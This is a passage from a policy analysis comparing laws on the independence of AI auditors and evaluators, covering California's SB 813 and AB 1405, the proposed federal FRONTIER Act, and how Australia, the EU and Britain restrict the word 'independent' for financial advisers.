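SB 813, a California law by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates the title of independent verification organization (IVO) for AI auditors. Auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for the designation. Sen. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), auditors do not have to apply, and developers do not have to hire an IVO, or undergo any audit, to do business in the state.

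Developers may still want an audit. If an AI system causes harm and someone sues, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers writing on Mondaq find the phrase unclear but suggest that courts might treat such an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause concerns the standard the audit followed, not who performed it, but a developer that expects lawsuits would probably still prefer an auditor with a state title.

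The agency must consider several factors when it decides whether an IVO is independent enough. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that make the payment or its size depend on the results. It must manage conflicts of interest so that financial relationships do not affect its judgment. It may not depend on the company for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control.

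This is close to AEF-1 and does as little to ease an IVO's fear of losing next year's contract. The law also sets no limit on how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer. The market-rate condition would bar a developer from overpaying for a favourable report, but it would be hard to apply because a field of a few dozen organisations has few established prices to compare.

The agency will have to interpret "operational dependence." If METR's reliance on Anthropic's offices and systems counted, no embedded evaluator could become an IVO. The agency will probably read the phrase more narrowly, because Governor Gavin Newsom has since asked it to consider requiring large developers to embed IVOs in their laboratories.

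An IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance policies or funding sources that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security information if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. Since the report covers changes in funding, a reader would need the original application to identify the initial sources, and the law does not require the agency to publish applications.

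The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take into account material misrepresentations in an IVO's application, audit reports or disclosures, and conflicts of interest that impair its independence. The law sets no fine, so an IVO that lied about its funding would risk losing its designation and facing any penalties other laws allow.

SB 813 does not prohibit an organisation without the designation from calling itself an "independent verification organization". A false claim that California had designated it would be straightforward deception. The phrase alone would be harder to challenge, because it sounds like an ordinary description of what many evaluators do.

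### Registration before a covered AI audit

AB 1405 goes further because auditors cannot opt out of it. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an auditor who checks whether a developer's controls match its framework is probably conducting a covered audit. A nonprofit that did this for free would also have to register, since the ban applies to conducting audits as well as selling them.

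To register, an auditor supplies a description of its services, a list of the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to any standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and gives the auditor a number, which the auditor must display clearly on all advertising for covered audits. Customers can use the number to look up the auditor. However, the auditor does not have to list its owners, funders or clients, so the registry will not show what ties it has.

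The independence rules apply to each covered audit. An auditor must turn the work down if its finances, business dealings, employment or any "other interest or relationship" could reasonably be thought to compromise its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself disqualify an auditor. Other relationships might include friendships like those SE Gyges criticised at METR, if the agency or a court decided that a reasonable person would expect them to affect the result.

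The law also bars an organisation from auditing a safety control that it materially designed or operated for a developer. This could prevent Goodfire, which plans to use its tools to help OpenAI correct undesired behaviour during training, from auditing that process under state law.

Legislators weakened the employment rules before they passed the bill. An earlier version barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company only while they take part in the audit. The research on credit-rating analysts described earlier supports a ban on job talks during the work. But an auditor who hopes for an offer can still write a lenient report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

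The rule on former employees also became narrower. The earlier bill would have barred auditors from auditing a developer that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final law, an auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if the developer employed them in the past 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Someone who left the developer's sales team last month could therefore audit its safety controls. So could the founder of the hypothetical nonprofit described earlier, who left the developer 18 months ago.

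The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules for this kind of work if they follow their professional standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accountant and another auditor doing the same job could therefore work under different definitions of independence, and only the accountant's comes with decades of detailed guidance. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

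AB 1405 requires every covered audit to end in a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The report must set out the scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. These details would have helped people who saw only HireVue's publicity about its audit, but the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and neither has to publish it. A company could still quote the most favorable sentence and leave out the limitations.

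An auditor that violates the law risks removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. The agency must first give it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report violations, which matters because only insiders can see many of the ties.

AB 1405's enforcement provisions are written for registered auditors. A firm that sold covered audits without registering would break the law, but it would have no registration to lose, and the bill sets no fine. The attorney general could probably act against the firm under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other statutes.

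The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, which reports on government hearings, Chamber representative Laura Bennett called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. At the same hearing, Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition urged a yes vote, saying that businesses could not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give AI similar credibility.

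Bennett had a point about quality. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that some may not be. Customers might also take a registration number as a sign of competence, although the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The objection is weaker against the independence rules, because a regulator can find out whether an auditor designed the control it is auditing, or was negotiating for a job, without any agreed method for testing AI.

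### When the California rules start

Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward on September 18, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish the requirements for becoming an IVO by May 1, 2027, instead of the January 1, 2028 deadline in SB 813. It must open the registry by December 1, 2027, instead of the January 1, 2029 deadline in AB 1405, and must start issuing registration numbers by the same date. The analysis on Mondaq gives the registry deadline as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another, but the order specifies December 1.

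Under the order, the ban on unregistered audits still takes effect on January 1, 2029. For about thirteen months before then, auditors will be able to register while unregistered competitors lawfully sell the same audits. Only customers who know about the registry will be able to tell from a registration number which auditors accepted the independence rules early.

Some descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the enacted text, refers to a new AI Standards and Safety Commission that would designate IVOs. A California Assembly analysis shows that this commission belonged to an earlier version of the bill, which would also have created separate minimum and advanced safety standards. The law that Newsom signed gives this role to the Government Operations Agency, which must develop its criteria from existing standards where it can.

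### Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois put the main duty on developers instead of auditors. Its law, SB 315, requires companies to implement their own frontier AI safety frameworks and a third party to report each year on whether they comply, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. Because developers write the frameworks themselves, one with a weak framework could pass every year, however independent the assessor was.

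A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further and require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI supported a narrower version. The short interval would give evaluators regular work, but some, such as SecureBio, already get far less time than AEF-1 recommends. A developer with several models might have outside testers working for much of the year, and the few existing evaluators would have to supply them.

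### Two kinds of assessor in the FRONTIER Act

The proposed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has separate rules for two assessors. Under the text introduced in July, a "large frontier developer" would have to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit" of whether it follows its own safety framework. The term covers developers that build the most computation-heavy models and, with their affiliates, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.

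The bill would not require auditors to have a licence, but an auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay for the audit as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill does not define "financial interest" in its list of terms. Shares would obviously count, but Accenture's position would be harder to judge because it and Anthropic are both investing heavily in their joint evaluation work. A lawyer for Accenture could call that an ordinary business contract, while a critic could answer that each firm has a large stake in the other's success.

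"Very large" frontier developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO. While the compliance auditor checks whether the developer kept to its framework, the IVO would judge whether the framework, and the developer's risk monitoring and safeguards, are good enough. In the bill, "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon. That judgment leaves far more room for bias than a compliance check.

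An applicant to become an IVO must therefore demonstrate its independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", not just from the developer it assesses. This closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, because an evaluator that OpenAI controlled could not become an IVO and assess Anthropic.

It is much less clear which organizations could meet the independence requirement. The bill would require very large developers to retain independent verification organizations (IVOs) but does not specify who pays them. Nor does it apply to IVOs the ban on result-based payment that covers the compliance auditor. If developers paid, every IVO would earn money from the industry it must be independent of. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would have 180 days after enactment to write conflict-of-interest rules. The rules would have to require reports on each IVO's funding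 and revenue, and internal audits of its staff and leadership.

Accenture might struggle to qualify as independent because it promotes Anthropic's tools, and perhaps even METR might because it uses developers' models for free. The sponsors left the Under Secretary to decide how strictly to interpret independence. A strict reading could exclude almost everyone with experience, while a loose one could admit firms whose main customers are developers.

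### What an IVO would certify, and who could sue it

An IVO would have to submit an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit a report before the government saw it. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The Under Secretary could review a redaction if the U.S. attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought it too broad. Anthropic's current arrangement with METR has no such outside review of redactions.

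The official in charge of the assessment would sign each report and certify, among other things, that the report omits nothing material and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest as the regulations define them. This is more useful to a regulator than a general claim of independence on a website, because a named person makes a specific statement that the regulator can check against a written definition.

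The bill also forbids an IVO to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission" in its reports and opinions. This clause is narrower than the FTC's ban on deception, which requires no proof of knowledge and also covers advertising. An IVO that exaggerated its independence in a sales brochure would not violate this clause of the FRONTIER Act.

The section on IVOs sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day, but these apply to developers. For an IVO, the main penalty would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a change compromised the IVO's independence from the industry, if its plan was materially misleading, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. An IVO could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.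 This exception gives the IVO a reason to report faults even if the developer would rather it didn't.

A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, unless it caused death or serious physical injury through wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

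Suppose the official who signed a certificate secretly held shares in the developer, and the model later carried out a cyberattack that cost a bank $2 billion but injured nobody. The bank could not recover its losses from the IVO, even if it proved that the certificate was false. A rival evaluator that lost a contract because of the same false claim would have a better chance of recovering its loss, because the catastrophe did not cause it.

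One argument for the immunity is that few organisations of METR's size would accept the work if one missed fault could expose them to claims in the billions, and insurers have little experience pricing this risk. But the immunity would remove one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful, and the bill would rely heavily on the Under Secretary to notice a false certificate.

The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs. The reports would cover how independent IVOs are from the AI industry, what threatens that independence and what changes would protect it. The reports would also include the number of licensed IVOs and whether they can meet demand. The number matters for independence because the Under Secretary would be reluctant to revoke a licence if there were only two or three IVOs.

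Another clause in the bill covers developers' own statements. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it would have to publish a report that includes the extent to which it used a third party to assess the model. It could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression about this. A developer that described a two-day test as a full outside evaluation might violate this rule, but one that described the work accurately and called a paid contractor "independent" could argue that the rule covers only the extent to which it used a third party.

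The FRONTIER Act would also displace some state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party auditing and independent verification for catastrophic risks. The summary names Illinois's SB 315 as a target. AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors, not developers. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so states could presumably still use their consumer-protection statutes against false claims of independence.

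### Three narrower definitions

New York City's Local Law 144 is older than these laws. Since 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to have a recent bias audit by an independent auditor and publish a summary. Under the city's rules, auditors are not independent if they helped use, develop or distribute the tool, or if during the audit they are employed by, or have a direct financial interest in, the employer or the tool's seller. They can charge for the audit. The rules apply only to the audit of a particular tool, so a firm that fails the independence test can still call itself independent elsewhere.

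The VET AI Act, a US Senate bill first introduced in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems. Under the bill, outside assessors would have to demonstrate financial independence from the developer and could not share employees with it. The financial requirement could exclude an assessor that depends on one developer's fees for its income, which California's laws do not clearly do.

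The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer searches early and cannot find a qualified one. Under the code, evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially and the developer does not control their conclusions. SB 813 has a similar test but leaves out financial dependence and sets conditions on payment in a separate clause.

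The four main sets of American rules compare as follows.

| Assessor | Permitted ties | What the assessor must disclose | Consequence of a misstatement | What requires approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVO under SB 813 | Market-rate pay that does not depend on results; no operational or management dependence | Methods and changes in funding, yearly, to the agency and Legislature | Possible suspension or loss of the title | Only the state designation |
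| Registered auditor under AB 1405 | Reasonable pay; no interest likely to impair independence; no review of its own work | Procedures and standards, to the public; results and limitations, to the client | Possible removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit |
| Compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Pay that does not depend on results; no financial interest in either direction | Conflicts of interest of the audit staff, in its report | No specific penalty for the auditor | Nothing |
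| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Independence from the AI industry, which regulations would define | Funding and revenue, to the government; a signed conflict certificate in each report | Loss of licence | Acting as an IVO |

### Voluntary tests and the word "independent"

None of these rules stops an unregistered evaluator that carries out voluntary tests from calling itself independent. AB 1405 comes closest, but it restricts covered AI audits, not use of the word "independent". If a developer invites an outsider to test whether a new model can find software flaws, and no state law requires the test or the controls behind it, the outsider does not need to register or meet the independence rules. It could own shares in the developer, publish the results under the heading "independent evaluation" and still comply with AB 1405. Only general deception law would apply, with the difficulties over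 nonprofits and misled customers described above.

Much of the best-known work could count as either a covered audit or a voluntary evaluation. METR's review of whether Anthropic had supported the conclusions in its risk report looks like an assessment of the company's internal processes, so it might be a covered audit if state law requires those processes. SecureBio's tests of a model's knowledge of biology look more like voluntary evaluation. The agency can adopt regulations, and a clear list of examples would help evaluators who do both kinds of work under the same name.

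Registration could make the word "independent" more misleading when an auditor does voluntary tests. A registered auditor has to meet the independence rules only when it conducts a covered audit, so it could do a voluntary test for a company in which it has a stake and still truthfully call itself a registered AI auditor. AB 1405 requires the registration number on advertising for covered audits but does not forbid it elsewhere. A hospital that saw the number beside the word "independent" might assume that the state's independence rules applied to the test.

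Developers have similar freedom in California, where neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 restricts what they may say about an assessor in their advertising. For voluntary work, a developer could describe a contractor as independent even if the contractor would fail the independence test for a covered audit.

The gap would be smaller if more tests became compulsory. Newsom's order asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and the agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The non-binding report proposes compulsory safety standards for developers of advanced AI. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests, carry out ongoing assessments and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

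According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence. California should also consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting AI companies hire their own auditors, a change similar to part of the Gujarat reform. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. State assignment would ease that pressure, but it was only one of several changes in Gujarat and might achieve less alone.

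Even then, a university researcher who tested a released chatbot without the developer's help would probably not need a licence, and might have fewer ties to the developer than any licensed firm. A law that reserved the word "independent" for licensed assessors would stop that researcher from using it truthfully, and the First Amendment is an obstacle to such a restriction.

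## Where has a government already reserved the word "independent"?

A reserved-word rule lets people use a word or title about themselves only if they meet set conditions. No American AI law reserves the word "independent", but financial regulators elsewhere have done so for years. Australia bars most financial advisers from using the word, and the EU and Britain let investment firms use it only on certain terms. Advisers and AI evaluators raise a similar worry because the public relies on them to judge products whose providers may be paying them.

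### Australia's section 923A

Section 923A of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001) restricts the words "independent", "impartial" and "unbiased", and any other expression "of like import" in any language. It applies to anyone who carries on a financial services business or provides a financial service. The restriction also covers longer phrases containing these words, so an adviser cannot put them in a business name.

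An adviser may use these words only if they meet several conditions. First, neither the adviser nor their employer may receive commissions, unless clients get them back in full, or pay from the issuer of a financial product based on how much business the adviser brings in. They also may not receive other gifts or benefits from an issuer that could reasonably be expected to have an influence.

The adviser must also work free from direct or indirect restrictions on the products involved, apart from those that come with the licence. The adviser must have no conflict of interest that arises from relationships with issuers and might reasonably be expected to influence the work. So an adviser who keeps one commission on a life insurance policy may not use the word "independent", even if every other client pays by the hour. The government does not have to show that the commission changed any advice.

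Using a restricted word without meeting the conditions is a criminal offence, and each further day of use is another offence. Defendants who say they meet the conditions must first produce some evidence of it. In ifa's *Experts weigh in on s923A breach penalties*, Brett Walker, a former investigator at the regulator's predecessor, said the consequences could include fines, a ban from the industry and loss of licence, though he expected the regulator to start with a formal undertaking to comply.

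### What Australian advisers did next

Some advisers who could not call themselves independent described themselves as "independently owned" or "non-aligned" instead. These phrases could be accurate, since a firm with no bank among its shareholders is independently owned even if it depends on commissions. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates advisers, took legal advice and decided that the phrases could still mislead clients. In 2017 it clarified that advisers could use them only if they met the conditions in section 923A. It gave firms six months to change their websites and documents, but allowed no grace period for "independent" itself.

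ASIC also considered approved product lists, which many firms use to limit what their advisers recommend. A firm probably cannot call itself independent if it makes recommending products off the list hard, but it probably can if the list is open or exceptions are easy to get. Fees charged as a percentage of a client's investments do not disqualify an adviser, because the client pays them, not the issuer.

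The next year, ASIC (2018) found false claims of independence by reading the industry's websites. It required four advice companies to stop making them and published the companies' names. It announced no fines or prosecutions in these cases.

Few Australian financial advisers seem to have kept calling themselves independent. The Independent Financial Advisers Association of Australia had attracted around 20 members within a month of its launch (May, 2010, *New industry body reinforces independence*). An adviser who tried to list all of the country's independent advisers found 14, according to Money Management's *Website names independent advisers*. Neither figure is a full count, and the association set its own membership rules, but they suggest that the conditions for using the word excluded nearly the whole profession.

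Australian advisers have criticised the rule from both sides. The Profession of Independent Financial Advisers (PIFA, 2025) told ASIC that its reading of the section is too narrow, because an adviser who earns a percentage of a client's investments has a reason not to suggest paying off a mortgage rather than investing more. PIFA's own members charge no such fees, so they would gain from a stricter reading. Another association, which represents independently owned firms, campaigned to change the definition after ASIC's 2017 decision (International Adviser, *Aussie IFA body pushes reform independent definition*).

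### A duty to say "not independent"

Section 923A originally barred advisers who failed its conditions from using the word "independent" but did not require them to disclose that they had failed. A client who did not know about the rule would learn nothing from the word's absence. Kenneth Hayne, the former judge who led a public inquiry into misconduct in Australian finance, recommended that such advisers explain in writing why they are not independent, impartial and unbiased. The Australian Treasury (2020) set out his proposal in its notes on the draft law, and the duty took effect on July 1, 2021.

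This is compelled disclosure, in which the law requires a speaker to state certain facts. Advisers who give personal advice to ordinary clients must include the statement in their Financial Services Guide, a document that introduces the firm and its fees. ASIC's rules (2024) require the statement to appear on the first substantive page, in a box, under a bold heading such as "Not Independent". The type must be at least as large as most of the other text, and the statement cannot go in a footnote.

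ASIC did not prescribe the wording, but its *Example lack of independence disclosure statement with annotations* (2024) provides a model. In it, an invented firm states that it is not independent because it receives commissions on life insurance and is partly owned by a company whose products it may recommend. These reasons are more useful to a client than the heading, because the strict Australian test requires the same heading from an adviser with one small commission and an adviser whose owner sells most of the recommended products.

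PIFA considers the whole approach inadequate and calls disclosure "camouflage". It cites the collapse of two investment funds, Shield and First Guardian, which affected more than 12,000 investors even though advisers already had to disclose their conflicts. The collapses show that disclosure did not prevent serious harm, but they do not show how many clients read the statement and went elsewhere.

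### The European rule

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, has applied since January 2018. Under Article 24(7), an investment firm may tell a client that its advice is independent, but it then takes on two duties.

A firm that calls its advice independent must assess a sufficient range of products on the market, varied enough in type and provider to suit the client's aims. It cannot limit itself to its own products or those of companies with which it has close ties. It must not accept and keep commissions or other benefits from third parties, apart from minor non-monetary ones. A firm that does not call its advice independent may keep some commissions if it meets other conditions, such as improving the service to the client.

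Better Regulation's *'Look-through' approach* reproduces an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, which says that a firm selling only its own funds cannot claim independence, even if those funds hold shares in hundreds of unrelated companies. However varied the holdings, the client is still choosing among one firm's products.

### Britain's second label

Britain introduced its own rule on December 31, 2012, before MiFID II applied. According to the Personal Finance Society's *Independent & Restricted* (2012), a firm could call itself independent only if its recommendations were unbiased, unrestricted and based on a "comprehensive and fair analysis of the relevant market". Britain later adopted the European wording and kept it after leaving the EU.

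Britain also requires a label for advice that is not independent. *COBS 6.2B Describing advice services*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, requires a firm to tell clients whether it gives "independent advice" or "restricted advice", in those terms. Restricted advisers who speak with an ordinary client must also say aloud that their advice is restricted and how. In one of the FCA's sample sentences, the adviser explains that the advice covers products from a limited number of companies.

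A firm may offer both services, but it can call itself independent only for the one that qualifies. It must keep the two sets of advisers separate, and generally no individual may provide both. California's AB 1405 requires no such separation between an auditor's covered audits and its voluntary tests.

The British rule on ownership is more relaxed than the Australian one. A product provider may own all or part of an independent advice firm, as long as the firm's assessment of the market is proportionate, unbiased and not limited to the owner's products. In Australia, ASIC's model statement gives part-ownership by a product issuer as a reason a firm is not independent.

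### Who kept the British label

Most British investment advice firms have kept the label "independent". Financial Planning Today's *Advice firm revenue rises to £6.5bn but adviser numbers fall* reports that in 2025, 88.1% of firms advising on retail investments gave only independent advice, 10.6% gave only restricted advice and 1.3% gave both.

The contrast with Australia probably has more to do with the income a firm must give up to call itself independent than with the honesty of its advisers. When Britain introduced the labels, it banned commissions on most retail investment products for both sorts of adviser. A British firm lost that income either way, and could keep calling itself independent by surveying enough of the market. An Australian firm would have to give up commissions that the law otherwise lets it keep, such as those on life insurance.

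Counting firms exaggerates how much British financial advice is independent, because restricted firms tend to be bigger. Professional Adviser's *Restricted sees almost two-thirds of all advice revenue* reports earlier FCA figures in which 14% of firms offered restricted advice, but that advice brought in 62% of the revenue from advisers' charges.

Some firms also tried to soften the "restricted" label by calling themselves "restricted whole of market", which suggested that they were restricted in name only. Private Banker International reported that Rory Percival, an FCA specialist, advised against the phrase because it would introduce a third category. He accepted that a pensions specialist could explain that it chose from the whole pensions market. According to Reichman's *Independent vs restricted advice*, Chris Smallwood, who ran a national network of independent advisers, wanted the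 FCA to ban such terms.

### Do clients understand the labels?

There is not much evidence that they do. ifa's *What it takes to become independent* describes an Australian survey by Roy Morgan Research of 40,000 people, many of whom were confused about whether their own financial planner was independent. The British regulator had enough doubts about its labels to ask the industry how it should name the different forms of advice, as Miller reported in *Another name change?*

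Clients seem to value independence when asked. In a PIFA survey of about 75,000 Australians, 84% said they would be more likely to form a long-term relationship with a "genuinely independent" adviser, according to ifa's *Independence and transparency valued by advice clients*. PIFA represents such advisers and ran the survey straight after Hayne's final report, when distrust of banks was high. Preferring an independent adviser also doesn't mean a client can recognise one.

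Courts now use the FCA's definition of "independent" financial advice, which the regulator may not have planned. The Court of Protection in England and Wales appoints deputies to manage money for people who cannot do so themselves, and its orders increasingly require deputies to take independent financial advice. The law firm Anthony Gold explains in *What Is The Difference Between An Independent Financial Adviser And A Restricted Adviser?* (2026) that older orders asking only for "financial advice" leave deputies unsure what kind of advice is enough. A judge can rely on the word "independent" because the FCA has defined it. Anyone who writes "independent evaluator" into an AI contract today has no such definition to rely on.

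### Did the rules drive advisers away?

The number of British firms giving independent financial advice fell from 4,729 in 2022 to 4,292 in 2024, according to Financial Planning Today's *Number of independent advice firms continues to fall*. This seems to be due more to larger firms buying smaller ones than to advisers abandoning the label. The number of restricted firms fell faster in 2024, by 7% against 5% for independent firms, and the FCA found in *Understanding financial advice market* that the number of advisers had stayed at around 31,000 since 2021.

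A more serious criticism is that British advisers dropped poorer clients. Before 2013, product providers paid commissions, so people with modest savings could get advice without an upfront bill. Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* reports that the reforms raised standards and reduced conflicts, but that higher compliance costs led many firms to concentrate on clients wealthy enough to pay ongoing fees. The FCA is still trying to fix this with final rules of December 2, 2026 (*PS26/27*), which take effect in June 2027 and make it easier for firms to advise on a narrow question.

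The labels are only partly to blame, since Britain introduced them together with the commission ban and higher qualifications. The same caution applies to Australia, where the number of advisers has also fallen. INTHEBLACK's *Can financial advice be saved* attributes that decline to compliance costs, the aftermath of Hayne's inquiry and the departure of the big banks. No study described here isolates the effect of reserving the word on the supply or quality of advice.

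### Europe's blacklist of unfair practices

The EU also has a rule about marks that applies beyond finance. Its 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists certain practices as unfair in all circumstances, including displaying a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent without the necessary authorisation, and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product. Regulators do not have to show that a blacklisted practice would affect an average consumer's decision, as they must for most other misleading claims.

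The trust-mark rule covers marks that somebody has the right to grant. If a state created a logo for licensed AI assessors, an unlicensed firm that displayed it to European consumers would break the rule. The rule does not cover the plain word "independent", because nobody owns the word or can authorise its use. The blacklist also covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it does not apply to a developer selling a chatbot to a bank.

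A 2024 amendment, which has applied since September 2026, goes further for environmental claims. It bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. A third party must monitor compliance with the scheme, and that party's competence and independence must be based on recognised standards. An environmental seal like Tested Green, which anyone could buy, would be illegal in the EU even if nobody could show that a customer had believed it. No such rule exists for AI safety labels.

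### Free expression outside the United States

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects commercial expression, but governments may restrict it by law when necessary in a democratic society for aims such as protecting the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments considerable latitude over commercial statements. In *markt intern* (1989), it accepted a German ban on a trade bulletin's criticism of a mail-order company. The judges split nine to nine, and the president cast the deciding vote.

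The same court reviewed a restriction much more strictly in *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998). Hans Hertel, a scientist, had published claims that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. A trade association of appliance makers persuaded the Swiss courts to forbid him, under a law on unfair competition, to repeat them. The European court found a violation because Hertel was taking part in a public debate about health and not merely selling something.

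The EU's Court of Justice has upheld something close to a reserved-word rule. EU law barred sellers of mineral water from suggesting that it was low in sodium unless it met a numerical limit. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), a company wanted to state, accurately, that its water contained little table salt, although the water contained a lot of sodium from another source. The court ruled that the restriction was compatible with freedom of expression because an accurate but incomplete statement can mislead.

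Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but its High Court has found that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication, which limits the laws that parliaments can pass. This freedom does little to protect advertisers. In *APLA v Legal Services Commissioner* (2005), the court upheld a New South Wales ban on lawyers advertising personal injury services, and the majority did not regard the advertisements as political communication.

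No court appears to have ruled on a free-expression challenge to section 923A, Article 24(7) or the British labels. These cases suggest that such a challenge would probably fail, at least if an adviser brought it over ordinary advertising. They are little help in predicting how an American court would rule on a similar law, because the First Amendment gives truthful advertising stronger protection.

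### Applying the rules to AI evaluators

Financial regulators based their restrictions on the word "independent" on facts that leave records, such as commissions, ownership and contracts. A similar rule for AI could be based on fees, shares and control over publication. It would also need a clause like Australia's, which covers words "of like import", since an evaluator barred from using "independent" could switch to "external" or "third-party". Requiring evaluators to produce evidence that they qualify would be even more useful than it is in finance, because outsiders cannot see many of the ties between evaluators and developers.

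The conditions in section 923A would need rewriting for AI auditors. If they were copied directly, with developers in the place of product issuers, Accenture could not call itself independent because Anthropic pays it. METR takes no money from developers, but its free use of their models might count as a benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence it. Apollo Research and Transluce can examine only what OpenAI approves, so they would have trouble meeting the condition on restrictions. If the rule disqualified all of them, mainly researchers with no inside access could call themselves independent, and they may know least about the models.

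The British test would be too lenient on ownership for AI evaluators. An advice firm owned by an insurer can show that it is fair by recommending a rival's policy. An evaluator that is owned by a developer and tests only that developer's models has no comparable way to show fairness, so the reason for tolerating ownership in finance doesn't apply to it.

When Britain banned commissions, financial advice firms could charge their clients instead, although poorer clients lost out. Readers of AI system cards do not pay the evaluators and would be unlikely to start. If a law barred evaluators that accept developers' money from calling themselves independent, those that kept the label would need funding from foundations or governments, which would create other ties. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so even a small fall in numbers would matter more than it did among Britain's thousands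 of advice firms.

Unlike most AI evaluators, financial advisers need authorisation to work, so ASIC and the FCA know who they are and can threaten their livelihood. Many AI evaluators also sell nothing to the public. Even in finance, Australians disagreed about whether the restriction on "independent" applied outside ordinary advice. Frontier Investment Advisers, which serves institutions, called itself "Australia's leading independent asset consultant" although pension funds own it. ASIC suggested to a parliamentary committee that it could, but *Are asset consultants caught same independent trap financial advisers* (Taylor, 2020) describes a legal opinion that the restriction applied to such firms too. An AI evaluator whose only clients are developers would raise the same question.

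The free-expression cases would also be less helpful to a government that tried to control evaluators' reports. An evaluator that advertises its services to developers resembles a financial adviser, but one that publishes a free report on whether a model could help someone build a weapon is closer to Hertel. In Australia, a report meant to influence AI legislation could well count as political communication.

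## Is calling oneself independent commercial speech?

Calling oneself "independent" can be commercial speech or not, depending on who uses the word and where. American courts treat speech as commercial if it proposes a sale or promotes a product or service, and they let the government restrict it for weaker reasons than it would need for other speech. European judges make a similar distinction, though less depends on it. They gave a company selling mineral water less freedom than a scientist warning people about microwave ovens.

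### How strictly courts review a restriction

Fraud and inherently misleading advertising have no First Amendment protection. For other speech, courts usually choose among three tests, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains in the context of disclosure laws.

| Speech | Review | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and inherently misleading advertising | None | That the statement really is fraudulent or inherently misleading |
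| Facts that the law makes a business disclose in its commercial speech | Lenient | The facts are uncontroversial, and the duty reasonably relates to a substantial interest without being too burdensome |
| Other commercial speech | Intermediate | The restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Most other speech, if the law restricts it because of its content | Strict | The restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which governments rarely manage to prove |

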